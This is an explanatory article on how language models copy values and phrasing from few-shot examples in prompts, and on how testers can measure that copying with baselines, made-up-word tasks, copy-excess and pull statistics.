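# Copying and generalising from examples in prompts: what language models do and how to test it

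## What an example in a prompt can pass on

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to get an answer. Many prompts include examples, which are sample answers, with or without the inputs they answer, that show what kind of answer the writer wants. Every example also contains specific details, and the writer may not care about any of them. For instance, a model given a sample invoice may copy only the layout, or it may also copy the sum onto the next customer's bill.

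Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Because the prompt is part of that text, anything in it can shift the probability of every token in the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities and soon becomes tiny, so researchers use its logarithm, the log-probability. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.5 and another 0.05, the log-probabilities are about −0.7 and −3.0, and the gap of 2.3 corresponds to a factor of ten. Log-probabilities are useful for studying examples because they can show how an example affects the probability of an answer that the model never wrote.

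Few-shot prompting means giving a model a handful of examples in the prompt and no further training. The practice goes back to the 2020 paper on GPT-3 by Brown and colleagues at OpenAI. According to AI Engineer's *prompting and in context learning*, they called a request without examples zero-shot, one with a single example one-shot, and one with several few-shot. In-context learning is the broader term for any use of material in the prompt to do a task while the model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

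When a program and not a person will read the answer, the writer of the prompt usually asks for structured output, meaning an answer in a fixed machine-readable form. The commonest is JSON, which writes data as named fields with values inside curly brackets. Suppose a company has a model read customer complaints and return JSON with an urgency from 0 to 100 and the team that should handle the matter. The prompt explains the task and then gives a format example, an example whose only job is to show the shape of the answer:

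`{"urgency": 73, "team": "billing"}`

A prompt includes an example output with an urgency of 73, but not the complaint it was for. A customer then writes that a kettle arrived with a cracked lid, and the model returns an urgency of 73. The model may have judged the complaint, or it may have repeated the example.

### How often prompts contain examples

The format example above is output-only. A full input-output example would add a complaint that merits the 73, such as one about a double charge on a credit card. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, counted both kinds in 57,640 distinct prompts from Python code on GitHub, using a language model to label each prompt for twelve techniques. The labelling guidelines require a full example to demonstrate the task with an input and the desired output, so samples that only illustrate a format do not qualify. Output-only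 examples make up 3.34% of technique uses, compared with 12.9% for requests for structured output. Full input-output examples are less common than instructions that split the task into steps, which account for 10.34%.

These are shares of technique uses, and one prompt can use several techniques, so the share of prompts may be higher. Assigning the model a role accounts for over 45% of all uses and can count only once per prompt, so prompts average at most about 2.2 uses each. By this labelling, output-only examples therefore occur in at most about 7.4% of prompts. The labelling probably misses some. In a manual check of 100 prompts, 98.5% of the 1,200 labels were right, but most of those labels record the absence of a technique, and four of the 18 errors were examples that the labelling model had missed, which is a lot for something this rare.

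In *From Prompts to Templates*, Mao, He and Chen (2025) found examples of the desired response in 19.9% of 2,163 templates. They did not separate examples that show only an output from full examples, and they kept only projects with some popularity and recent activity, from a collection that ends in January 2024, so the two studies need not conflict. JSON was the most common output format in their templates after plain text. Only a minority of prompts in published code include examples, but software sends the same prompt with every new input, so any influence the 73 has applies to every complaint.

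### Format, range, rule and values

A model can get the *format* of an answer from the example about urgency 73 and billing, which has two named fields, one holding a bare number and the other a lower-case word in quotation marks. The example also hints at the *range* of permitted answers. Someone who saw only this example could guess that the urgency scale does not stop at 5 or 10, that numbers other than multiples of ten are allowed, and that teams have short names.

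This example has no input, so it can't pass on a *rule* linking input to answer. If the prompt had paired it with the complaint about the double charge, the model could have learned that the company sends money matters to billing and treats a double charge as pressing but not an emergency. One such pair would still not determine the rule, because urgency could depend on the sum of money involved or on how angry the customer sounds.

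That leaves the particular *values*, 73 and "billing". An example cannot do without them, and the next complaint will often call for others.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) has a similar list for tasks in which a model chooses among given answers: the pairing of inputs with labels, the set of labels, the format, and the kind of text the inputs come from. Particular values are not a separate item, which makes sense for such tasks. If a model has to mark reviews as positive or negative, two examples can cover all the permitted answers, so the values in the examples are the same as the range. When the answer is a number from 0 to 100 or a sentence of free text, the values and the range differ, and a model can respect the range while ignoring the values, or the reverse.

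### Copying, abstraction, suggestibility and format compliance

In *copying*, a model reuses a value, phrase or step from an example where the task calls for something else. In *abstraction*, it uses what the examples have in common, such as a rule, format or scale, to produce an answer that they do not contain. A model that returns well-formed JSON with urgency 35 and team "shipping" for the cracked kettle has abstracted the format. If it returns 73 and "billing" instead, it has copied at least the team.

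*Format compliance* is the degree to which an answer has the required structure, whatever its content. The copied reply complies fully. A reply such as "Not very urgent, I would pass it to shipping" fails on format but may be the better judgement. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) names two other kinds of error. An out-of-space answer is outside the permitted set, such as the team "legal" at a company that has no legal team. An answer that is in space but out of format means something permitted but is worded in a way the checking software does not recognise, such as "Billing Dept." for "billing".

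*Suggestibility* is a change in the substance of an answer caused by a value in the prompt that carries no information about the case at hand. In the output-only example, the 73 carries no information about kettles, so if it moves the kettle's rating from 35 to 50, that is suggestibility, and it is a fault. If the prompt shows the double charge next to the 73, the number becomes information about the scale. A model that makes the same 15-point change in light of that information is abstracting from the example, as intended.

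Even a bare 73 is weak evidence of where most values fall if the writer picked a typical one, as people tend to do. A new clerk who saw it on a form might reasonably infer that most complaints fall in the seventies. The definition assumes an arbitrary value, however, so a tester who wants to judge a model by it should say in the prompt that the values are placeholders.

Some replies fit these definitions awkwardly. Suppose the next complaint concerns an unexplained charge and the model answers "billing". The task calls for that answer, so by definition this is not copying, even if the model would have answered "billing" to any complaint. If copying were defined by what went on inside the model instead, nobody could diagnose it from answers. A correct repetition doesn't show whether the model would repeat the answer regardless of the complaint, so it is better to also check what the same model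 answers when a different team is right.

A reply of 71 or 75 is not copying either, since neither number is in the example. But it may well show suggestibility, if the model would have said 35 without the example. A tester who counts only exact repetitions will miss part of the influence, perhaps most of it, and so has to measure the average answer too.

Copying is harder to judge in phrases. Suppose the JSON has a third field for a summary, and the example's summary is "Customer is upset about a duplicate charge." For the message about the kettle, the model writes "Customer is upset about a cracked lid," reusing the wording but not the duplicate charge. Some of this is to be expected, because Long and colleagues found that models writing stories and summaries imitate the style of the examples even when nobody asks them to. Whether it counts as copying depends on what the phrase asserts.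 If the customer is upset, the opening words work as part of the format. But if the customer sent a cheerful note asking for a new lid, "upset" is false and most likely came from the example.

### Why neither a 73 nor a good score settles the matter

If the example shows a rating of 73 and the model rates the complaint about the cracked kettle at 73, the model might have copied the number. It might also have given that rating without the example, or favour 73 over nearby numbers for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Testing for copying requires a comparison, over many complaints, with the *baseline*, which is the same prompt without the example. The *copy excess* is the rate at which the model returns the example's exact number when the example is present, minus the rate at which it returns that number at baseline. If, say, the model returned 73 for 2% of complaints at baseline and 10% with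 the example, the example would account for about four in five of the 73s, but no single reply would show whether the example had caused it. A reply of 50 doesn't rule out the example's influence either, because the baseline answer might have been 35.

Accuracy alone doesn't show what a model has taken from an example, though most teams already measure it. If 60% of the company's complaints belong to billing, a model that always puts "billing" in the team field scores 60% without using anything the customers wrote. An example can also raise the score just by getting the model to answer in a format the marking software can read.

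Long and colleagues measured how much of the gain from examples is of this kind. They ran four models on nine classification datasets, without examples and then with five, and split the change in accuracy into three parts:

gain = (S + F + D) / N

Here N is the number of test questions. S is the number of correct answers gained because replies moved into the permitted set, minus the number lost because replies moved out of it. F is the same count for replies that moved into or out of a wording the software recognises. D covers only questions where both replies were permitted and recognisable, and is the number that went from wrong to right minus the number that went from right to wrong. With randomly chosen examples, S and F were always positive and accounted for a large part of the gain. D was unstable, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model, because the examples spoiled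 about as many answers as they corrected. A plain instruction that listed the permitted labels did about as well as the examples. Much of what the models picked up from the examples was which words to answer with, so the higher score alone does not show that they learned the task.

Min and colleagues had already studied the same problem by damaging the examples. They gave models 16 examples each, on up to 26 datasets, and replaced the correct labels with random ones from the permitted set. This removes the rule linking inputs to labels but keeps the format and the range of labels. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points and, in most set-ups, stayed well above the scores with no examples. Replacing the labels with random English words, which removes the range as well, lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points where the model predicted the label directly from the input. Evidently the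 models had already learned a good deal about sentiment or paraphrase in training, and the examples served mainly to show what form the answer should take.

It is unclear how far this result generalises. The largest model in the experiment was GPT-3, and one smaller model, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023) lists later studies in which correct pairing of inputs and labels made a significant difference, and one in which models learned reversed labels from the prompt. So models do sometimes learn the rule from the examples, but a tester cannot tell this from right answers alone, because a model that learned the rule in training would give the same ones.

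A model can give correct answers by copying. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ordinary tests, reusing the output pattern of a similar example and working out the answer from the whole prompt lead to the same output. A correct answer therefore shows that the prompt helped, but not how. Distinguishing the two requires prompts on which they lead to different answers. On such prompts, about a third of the 17 models tested tended to give the copied answer.

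## Building test prompts in which copying and following the rule give different answers

For copying and following the rule to give different answers, one example in the prompt must closely resemble the new case but have an answer that is wrong for it. The rest of the prompt must make the rule clear. The rule should also be new to the model, so that the model cannot get the right answer from its training.

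### A made-up language with one combination missing

Yang and colleagues met these conditions with made-up words. Each of their prompts sets out a small language in which one ending marks size and another marks number. In shortened form:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
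```

The first four lines define the endings. The next three show how to combine them, size first and then number, and cover three of the four possible combinations. The last line tests the fourth, "big many", on a new word. Applying the definitions gives wug-or-nak, while copying the closest example, "big one zud", and changing only the word gives wug-or-um. Both answers begin with wug-or, so any difference in their probabilities comes from the final ending, "nak" or "um".

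Calling "big one zud" the closest example is partly a convention. "Small many vok" also shares one value with the request, and copying from it would give wug-il-nak. Models did not consistently favour either of the shown combinations in a version of the test with Southern Quechua nouns, which suggests that they tend toward whatever forms the prompt contains. It is therefore safer to record both kinds of copy.

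The real prompts show every definition and combination on two different words and shuffle the lines. Each prompt also uses newly drawn words and endings, so "nak" has no fixed meaning that a model could have learned. Models could have learned the answers to the Quechua version in training, so the researchers tested them on it without any examples, having them choose among the four combinations. The models were right 21 to 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the researchers left the one model clearly above chance out of their ranking.

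### Scoring the two answers

Let p_r be the probability that the model gives the answer that follows the rule, and p_c the probability it gives the copied answer. Yang and colleagues compare them in two equivalent ways:

m = log p_r − log p_c

P(copy) = p_c / (p_c + p_r) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

A positive m means the model gives the rule's answer a higher probability than the copied answer, and a P(copy) above 0.5 means the reverse. For example, if log p_r is −2.1 and log p_c is −1.2, then m is −0.9. The probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.30, so P(copy) is 0.30 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

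Although P(copy) is 0.71, this model would write the copied form only about 30% of the time, because the two answers together have just 42% of the probability. The other 58% is on other text, which P(copy) leaves out. Yang and colleagues therefore also report how often the right form ranks first among all four combinations, and how often the model writes it unaided.

### What 17 models did

All 17 models are open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and compute these probabilities. Six models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. The table includes models from each group. The number in a model's name is how many weights it has, in millions (M) or billions (B).

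| Model | P(copy) | Right form ranks first | Writes right form | Writes copied form | Stops after one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 75% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% | 86% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 84% | 54% | 2% | 34% |
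| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 4% |

Model size does not explain the grouping. Pythia 12B favours the copy, while Qwen3 1.7B, with a seventh as many weights, favours the rule. Size does matter within some families, such as Qwen2.5, where P(copy) falls from 0.86 in the smallest model to 0.02 in the largest. In the five Pythia models, it stays between 0.73 and 0.91 with no clear trend. The largest of the 17 models has 13 billion weights, so the results are not direct evidence about the much larger models behind commercial services.

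The last two columns show why P(copy) is not enough on its own. Qwen2.5 0.5B scores 0.86, which means it gives the copied form a higher probability than the right answer, but it wrote the copied form on only 7% of prompts. It mostly wrote neither, because it usually stopped after one ending.

The preference depends on the closest example. When the researchers deleted that example's two lines, Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B switched to favouring the right form. Deleting two unrelated lines hardly changed m.

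Spelling affected the results in the Quechua version, which at first separated the suffixes so that each was its own token. In standard spelling, the software that splits text into tokens often fused a suffix with the end of the noun, and eight of the ten models then ranked the right form first on at most 10% of prompts. A tester who sees a model fail should check how the text was split into tokens before concluding that the model cannot apply the rule.

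### Which words in the prompt decide the answer

Attention is the step in these models where the computation at one token uses information from earlier tokens. Yang and colleagues blocked attention from the position of the answer to chosen words but left those words in the prompt. In Pythia 2.8B, blocking the ending of the closest example (the "um" above) moved m from −2.1 to +2.6, so the model now favoured the right answer. In Qwen3 8B, blocking the requested value (the "many" in the last line) moved m from +8.9 to −1.5, so the model now favoured the copy.

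They compared the two influences using a quantity D, the average size of the change in m from blocking the closest ending minus the average size of the change from blocking the requested value. D is positive when the closest ending has the larger effect and negative when the requested value does. In the Pythia models they measured, the closest ending had about twice the effect of the requested value. In the models that favour the rule, the requested value had several times the effect of the closest ending.

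Low numerical precision can distort such measurements. In the Pythia models, D was 12 to 105% larger with 16-bit arithmetic, which is usually used to save memory, than with 32-bit arithmetic. The difference did not move any model to another group, but rounding could change the outcome if the results were closer.

To test whether the copying models register the request at all, the researchers replaced a model's internal representation of the requested word with the one from a prompt that requested the other value. When the new request was for a combination already in the prompt, the Pythia models followed it on 59 to 69% of prompts. When it was for the missing combination, they followed it on at most 8%, whereas Qwen3 8B did so on 91%. The Pythia models therefore register the request but can rarely build a form that the prompt doesn't contain. Switching off the five attention heads (separate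 units of attention) that most favoured the copy lowered P(copy) in several models without reversing the preference, so the copying doesn't come from a few removable parts.

### How the ability develops, and what training produces it

Some developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, show that the model learned parts of the task before the whole. It learned to repeat the new word after about 11 billion tokens of training text, to choose the right ending for size alone after 76 billion, and to do so for number alone after 338 billion. D turned negative between 336 and 630 billion tokens, which means the request now mattered more than the closest example. But the right form ranked first no more often than chance until about 1.5 trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion on a new set of prompts. It took until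 3.6 trillion tokens for the model to write the right form on 15% of prompts.

Yang and colleagues followed 17 such training runs. Seven ended above chance, and in all seven D was negative by the time accuracy rose above chance, though one run had already passed both points at its first public checkpoint. D did not stay below zero in any of the other ten. In one run, however, D stayed near zero until after accuracy had begun to rise, and when the researchers trained Pythia 1.4B directly on the task, the two changes happened at almost the same time. Still, a model that scores at chance may already have started to rely on the request, and a tester who looks only at accuracy will miss this.

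The Pythia models stopped training at 300 billion tokens, before the point at which OLMo-2 7B switched. That may be one reason they copy, but it can't be the only one, since OLMoE-1B-7B, also in the study, trained on 5 trillion tokens and never switched.

The training experiments are more informative about causes. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2 1.7B, a small Hugging Face model that tends to copy, for another billion tokens. In one version, they replaced 3% of the text with synthetic documents containing definitions of endings followed by questions about them. The words and endings differed from those in the test. P(copy) fell from 0.82 to almost zero within 50 million tokens, and by the end the model wrote the missing form on 99% of prompts, compared with 1% after training on ordinary text. Natural passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect.

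Suppressing copying did not help either. In a smaller SmolLM2 model, the researchers penalised the ten heads that most favoured the copy until they almost stopped attending to the closest ending. P(copy) ended at about 0.56, and the model never wrote the missing form. By contrast, synthetic documents in which every requested combination already appeared on another word worked about as well as documents in which one was missing. The model apparently needed practice in answering from temporary definitions.

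The improvement was narrow. After the researchers trained small add-on sets of weights for five models of 7 to 8 billion weights, the models wrote the missing form on 91 to 100% of prompts. On other tests of combining known parts, no model met the criterion for improvement that the researchers had set in advance. One model's score fell by 17 to 22 points on SCAN, which tests translating commands into sequences of actions.

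Another kind of training used exercises that a language model made by rewriting real documents. Each exercise defines a label or term and then asks a question about it. Training SmolLM2 1.7B on these exercises raised its accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on one question-sorting dataset and by 3.7 on another, but did not change its performance on the made-up-word task. A model that passes one test of this kind may therefore fail another, so the safest test uses the same format and kind of rule as the application.

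### Earlier tests that changed the labels

Earlier researchers mostly studied this question by changing the labels of examples. The random-label experiment by Min and colleagues showed that models did not need inputs to be paired with their correct labels. It did not show whether models could use correct pairings, because random labels contain no rule to follow.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2023) reversed the labels instead, so that every positive review in the examples was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive", but still scored replies against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples then keeps its accuracy, while one that scored 80% before drops to 20% if it follows the reversal perfectly. A score near 50% is ambiguous, because a model that guesses would also get it.

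The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels most of the time. Small models hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50%. The researchers also replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar", so that their meaning gave no help. Large models lost much less accuracy than small ones in this test. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, improved performance with unrelated labels but made models less likely to follow reversed ones.

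Researchers still disagree about whether small models can follow reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that they cannot, citing a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero. But this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. Llama 3.1 8B labelled over 90% of reviews correctly without examples, but gave the reversed label for 52 to 53% of them when given eight examples with reversed labels. The examples clearly affected its answers, but guessing would produce about the same result.

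*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it covers, some with little over a billion weights, learned reversed labels on tasks that depend on understanding the given text. It scored replies against the reversed labels and checked whether adding examples raised the score. This may be an easier standard than requiring the reversed answer most of the time, since the score can start rising long before a model reaches that point.

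A test can also give every example the same label. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" to "cat" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51 to 86% when the labels were balanced. Random labels had done little harm because they still included both permitted answers. Adding one correctly labelled dog at the end of the list raised accuracy from 0 to 100%, but adding the same example at the start had no effect.

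Liu concludes that models treat the labels in the examples as a complete list of permitted answers. The strongest evidence comes from a version with nonsense labels such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", in which "dog" got less than 0.2% of the probability. This is weak evidence of copying, because a person who saw only nonsense labels would probably answer with one too. The limit was also much looser with real animal names. When no example had the label "dog", Llama 3.2 1B still gave it 35% of the probability and Qwen3 8B gave it 41%.

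One of Liu's experiments shows how to test format and content separately. The examples were labelled "very positive" or "very negative". Whichever labels the examples had, the probability that the answer began with "very" rose from under 0.1% to between 74 and 98%. The probability of "positive" after "very" was 80 to 86% if all the examples were positive and 5 to 17% if all were negative. The first probability measures whether the model copied the wording, and the second whether the examples also influenced its judgement. The models had at most 8 billion weights and no instruction tuning. In one tuned model, adding the usual chat markers cut the main effect to 18 points, and in another the pattern reversed, so a tester should use the same chat format as the application.

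None of these label tests separates copying from following a rule. A model that gave each new review the label of the most similar example would pass the reversed-label test just as well as one that had worked out that the labels were reversed. The test does show whether the prompt can outweigh what the model learned in training.

### Rules, similar examples and stored words

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) came closer to the later design by using items with two features, only one of which determines the label. Suppose red circles and red squares are labelled "dax", and blue squares are labelled "wup". The simplest rule is that colour determines the label, so a blue circle should be "wup". But a blue circle resembles the red circle as much as it resembles the blue square, so a model that goes by overall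 similarity should divide its answers about equally between the two labels.

Small networks that the researchers trained from scratch followed the rule completely if they had learned the items during training. If the items appeared only in the prompt, the networks went by similarity. With items in the prompt, a language model with 70 billion weights was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion less so, and one with 1 billion hardly at all. The largest model tended to go by colour even when neither feature was the better guide, so the researchers measured that tendency separately and counted only the shift beyond it.

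Training a small network on sequences that required the rule made it follow rules from the prompt too, which fits what Yang and colleagues later found about practice. The two tests differ mainly in their answers. In the test by Chan and colleagues, the right label is already in the prompt, and a model that relies on similarity should split its answers evenly, which is hard to distinguish from random guessing. In the test with made-up words, a model that copies should give one specific wrong answer, and the right answer has to be put together from parts.

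A model can give the right answer for a new case without stating the rule correctly. In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models five examples of a hidden rule for changing lists of numbers. For lists of three numbers, Claude 3.5 stated the rule correctly in 44% of cases but gave the right answer for a new list in 79%. Models did better when one of the examples was close to the new case. The percentages are for 2024 models and will have changed, but the gap is still a reason to test both.

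The choice of strings also affects the result. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, measured plain copying by giving models a sequence of random tokens, some filler, and the start of the same sequence again. Pythia models with at least 410 million weights continued it correctly in 93 to 100% of cases. The models could not have memorised these sequences, so copying from the prompt is a general ability. But accuracy was lower for rarer tokens at every model size. It also fell when random tokens interrupted the pattern. With a gap of ten tokens, Pythia 12B's accuracy dropped from nearly 100% to between 65 and 71%. If the copied answer in a test consists of rare tokens and the right answer of common ones, a model may score low on copying only because rare tokens are harder to copy. Yang and colleagues drew both endings at random from the same list, which avoids this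 bias on average.

Besides applying a rule or copying one example, a model may rely on its memory of many similar words. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) studied how GPT-J turns made-up adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". The prompts gave no examples, so any similar words the model drew on came from training. The researchers fitted two simpler programs to GPT-J's training text, one that derives rules and one that compares a new adjective with every stored one.

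For made-up adjectives in "-able" and "-ish", where English is regular, both programs matched GPT-J equally often, so these words could not show which program describes it better. For adjectives in "-ous", which are irregular, the program that compares stored words matched GPT-J in 70% of cases, and the better version of the rule program did so in 66%. For "-ive", the figures were 69% and 66%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

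These margins are small, and real words provide a better argument. GPT-J was more confident about frequent nouns than about rare ones even in the most regular classes, and a rule that applies to the whole class should not depend on how often a word occurs. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that none of the classes depends on a rule. That seems too strong, because a model could apply a rule and also memorise frequent words. For testing, the finding is a reason to use words that do not closely resemble real ones, so that training has not already made either the copied or the right answer more likely.

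### Counting answers when a service hides probabilities

P(copy) and m require log-probabilities, which some commercial services no longer provide. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, requests to its current models must leave out the log-probability options and the settings that control how randomly tokens are chosen. Testers also used to write the start of the answer themselves, up to the point where copy and rule diverge, but Claude models from version 4.6 on reject such requests with an error, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

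When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its answer depends on that reasoning, which varies from run to run. A single run therefore would not give the overall probability of a copied answer, even with log-probabilities. Reasoning is always on in several of Anthropic's newest models.

The alternative is to collect many replies and count. The company with the customer complaints could turn the made-up words into queue codes. One prompt might give the rule that a code starts with "KO" for damage or "RU" for charges, and ends with "em" for private customers or "ta" for businesses. Its examples could be a private damage complaint with the code KO-em, a private charge complaint with RU-em and a business charge complaint with RU-ta. The new complaint is from a café whose coffee machine arrived dented. Following the rule gives KO-ta, and copying the code of the other damage complaint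 gives KO-em. Every prompt should have new codes and new complaints. The tester should also check separately that the model can tell damage from charges and businesses from private customers, because misreading a complaint can produce the same wrong code as copying.

Before looking at any replies, the tester fixes the categories: the rule's answer, the copied answer, another code from the prompt, and anything else. Suppose 200 prompts with one reply each give 130 rule answers, 46 copies and 24 others. The copying rate is 23%, but another 200 prompts would give a somewhat different number. Yang and colleagues use the Wilson interval for some of their proportions, and it suits this purpose. For a share p of n replies, its centre and half-width are

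centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here the interval runs from 18 to 29%. The closest counterpart to P(copy) leaves out the 24 other replies: 46 out of 176 is 26%, with an interval from 20 to 33%.

Counting copied replies is imprecise when copying is rare. If none of the 200 replies is a copy, the interval still reaches up to 1.9%, whereas a log-probability would show a copied answer with a chance of one in a thousand. The formula also assumes that replies are independent. Ten replies to each of 20 prompts contain less information than 200 replies to different prompts, because one odd prompt can produce ten copies. In that case the tester can draw 20 prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's replies together, recompute the rate, repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that holds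 the middle 95% of the results.

The deletion check needs no access to the model's workings either. The tester removes the private damage complaint from each prompt, runs the prompts again and compares the number of KO-em answers. If the number stays at 46, the model was probably not copying that example.

For classification tasks, Anthropic suggests replacing pre-written answer openings with a field that accepts only listed values. This prevents malformed replies, but it also changes the test, because the model now only has to pick the right answer from a list. In the made-up-word task, for example, OLMo-2 7B ranked the right form first among the four combinations on 69% of prompts but wrote it unaided on 30%.

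## Choosing the values shown in a test example and measuring their pull

With queue codes, the tester only has to count right answers and copies. Urgency ratings are harder to score, because two sensible clerks might rate the cracked kettle 30 and 40, and a model given an example with a rating of 73 might answer 73, 60 or 45. To detect the example's influence, the tester can change the number in it and see whether the model's ratings change too. A *probe example* is one whose content the tester chooses so that its influence on the answer is easy to recognise and measure.

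### Picking numbers for the urgency field

The tester first runs a few hundred complaints through the baseline prompt, which should still describe the two JSON fields in words. Otherwise, many replies may contain no readable urgency rating. The tester then calculates the mean rating and counts how often the model returned each number.

That list shows which numbers will make good probes. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 100. The three most common ratings made up 78 to 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 permitted numbers. Llama 4 Maverick gave a rating of 90 in more than a third of its replies. If urgency ratings cluster like this, an example with a 90 is nearly useless as a probe, because a rise from 36 to 41% is hard to distinguish from chance in a few hundred replies. A rise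 from 1 to 6% would be obvious. Numbers such as 73 and 27 are therefore usually safer than 75 and 25, but urgency ratings may cluster differently from confidence ratings, so the tester should go by the baseline for the actual task.

A drawback of unusual numbers is that a count of exact matches can miss their pull. If the example shows 73, a model that nearly always answers in multiples of five may move from 60 to 70 or 75, which only the mean would show.

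The values should lie on both sides of the baseline mean. If the tester tries only a 73 and the ratings rise, the number may have raised them, but so may the presence of an example, for instance because a sample report makes any complaint look more official. The tester can separate these explanations by also trying an example with a 27. Ratings should then fall below the baseline if the number is responsible, but rise again if the presence of an example is.

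Using four or six values is better still, because a single unusual number then can't determine the result. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) began with 10 and 65, the numbers from a famous psychology experiment in which people saw a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. Descriptions of that experiment may be in the models' training data, so the study also used other pairs, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90, always 55 points apart.

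The same study shows how to measure the mean in an open-weight model without collecting any replies. The tester computes the probability of every answer from 0 to 100, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and calls the result p_i for the answer i. The expected answer is then

expected answer = 0·p_0 + 1·p_1 + … + 100·p_100

This can reveal shifts too small to show up in a few hundred replies, but like P(copy), it leaves out everything else the model might write.

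The tester should pair complaints with values at random. If the company used the 73 during a product recall and the 27 in a quiet week, the ratings would differ for reasons unrelated to the example. Running every complaint with every value, in separate calls, is even better because the tester can then compare ratings of the same complaint. Repeating the same call many times is often a waste. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, put each question to a model 30 times, at a setting that allows considerable randomness. In 78 of 108 cases, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave practically the same number every time. Thirty nearly identical replies contain little more information than one, so the money is better spent on testing more complaints.

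Finally, the tester should include an irrelevant number, because a 73 anywhere in the prompt might make the model more likely to write 73. For some complaints, the tester can put the line "Form version 27" above an example with an urgency of 73, and for others, "Form version 73" above an example with an urgency of 27. Both prompts contain both numbers, so any difference in the ratings must come from where the numbers appear. If the model returns 73 just as often when 73 is only the form version, putting it in the example's urgency field does not make the model more likely to copy it.

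### Copy excess and pull

Two measures summarise the results. One is the copy excess, the rise over baseline in how often the model returns the example's exact value. The other is the pull, which compares the mean ratings with a high and a low example value:

pull = (mean with high value − mean with low value) / (high value − low value)

Suppose the company gets the following results, which are invented. At baseline the mean rating is 52, and the model returns 73 for 1% of complaints. With an example of 73, the mean is 58, and the model returns 73 for 18% of complaints. With an example of 27, the mean is 47. Then

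copy excess = 18% − 1% = 17 percentage points

pull = (58 − 47) / (73 − 27) = 11/46 ≈ 0.24

Raising the number in the example by ten points therefore raises the average rating by about 2.4 points. A pull of 0 means the average does not depend on the number, and a pull of 1 means the average rises by one point for each point added to the number, as it would if the model always copied. With more than two values, the pull is the slope of a straight line fitted to the average ratings, and a plot shows whether the line fits them well.

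The copy excess can also be used to estimate how much of the 6-point rise comes from copying. If the 17% of replies that turned into 73 would otherwise have averaged 52, they raise the mean by 0.17 × (73 − 52), or about 3.6 points. The remaining 2.4 points, two fifths of the rise, come from answers that moved without becoming 73, so a tester who only counted 73s would miss them. The mean of the replies other than 73 confirms this shift, rising from 51.8 at baseline to 54.7 with the example.

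This estimate depends on which complaints the model copies for. If it would have rated most of them 65 without the example, copying explains only 1.4 points of the rise, but if it would have rated them 38, copying explains all of it. A tester who also ran the same complaints without the example can look up these baseline ratings instead of assuming them.

Copying rates can be compared only when the answers use the same scale. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, had models estimate probabilities on scales of different lengths. On shorter scales, the models repeated numbers from the problem much less often, yet their estimates were less accurate. A figure such as 30% has no obvious counterpart on a scale from 0 to 7, so fewer matches don't necessarily mean that the figure had less influence. The company will need a new baseline if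 it changes its urgency scale from 0–100 to 0–10.

A pull towards the value shown is not always a fault. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores other texts, an answer that already has a score in order to anchor the judge's scale. The writer of the prompt wants this pull, because the judge sees the answer along with its score. A pull towards a bare placeholder such as the 73, which has no answer attached, is suggestibility.

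### Scores that fall whatever the number

In the invented results, the example with 73 raised the ratings and the example with 27 lowered them. If the example with 27 had produced a mean of 57 instead of 47, the pull would be 1/46, or about 0.02, even though both examples would have raised the ratings by 5 or 6 points. Adding an example would then clearly affect the ratings, but the number in it would hardly matter.

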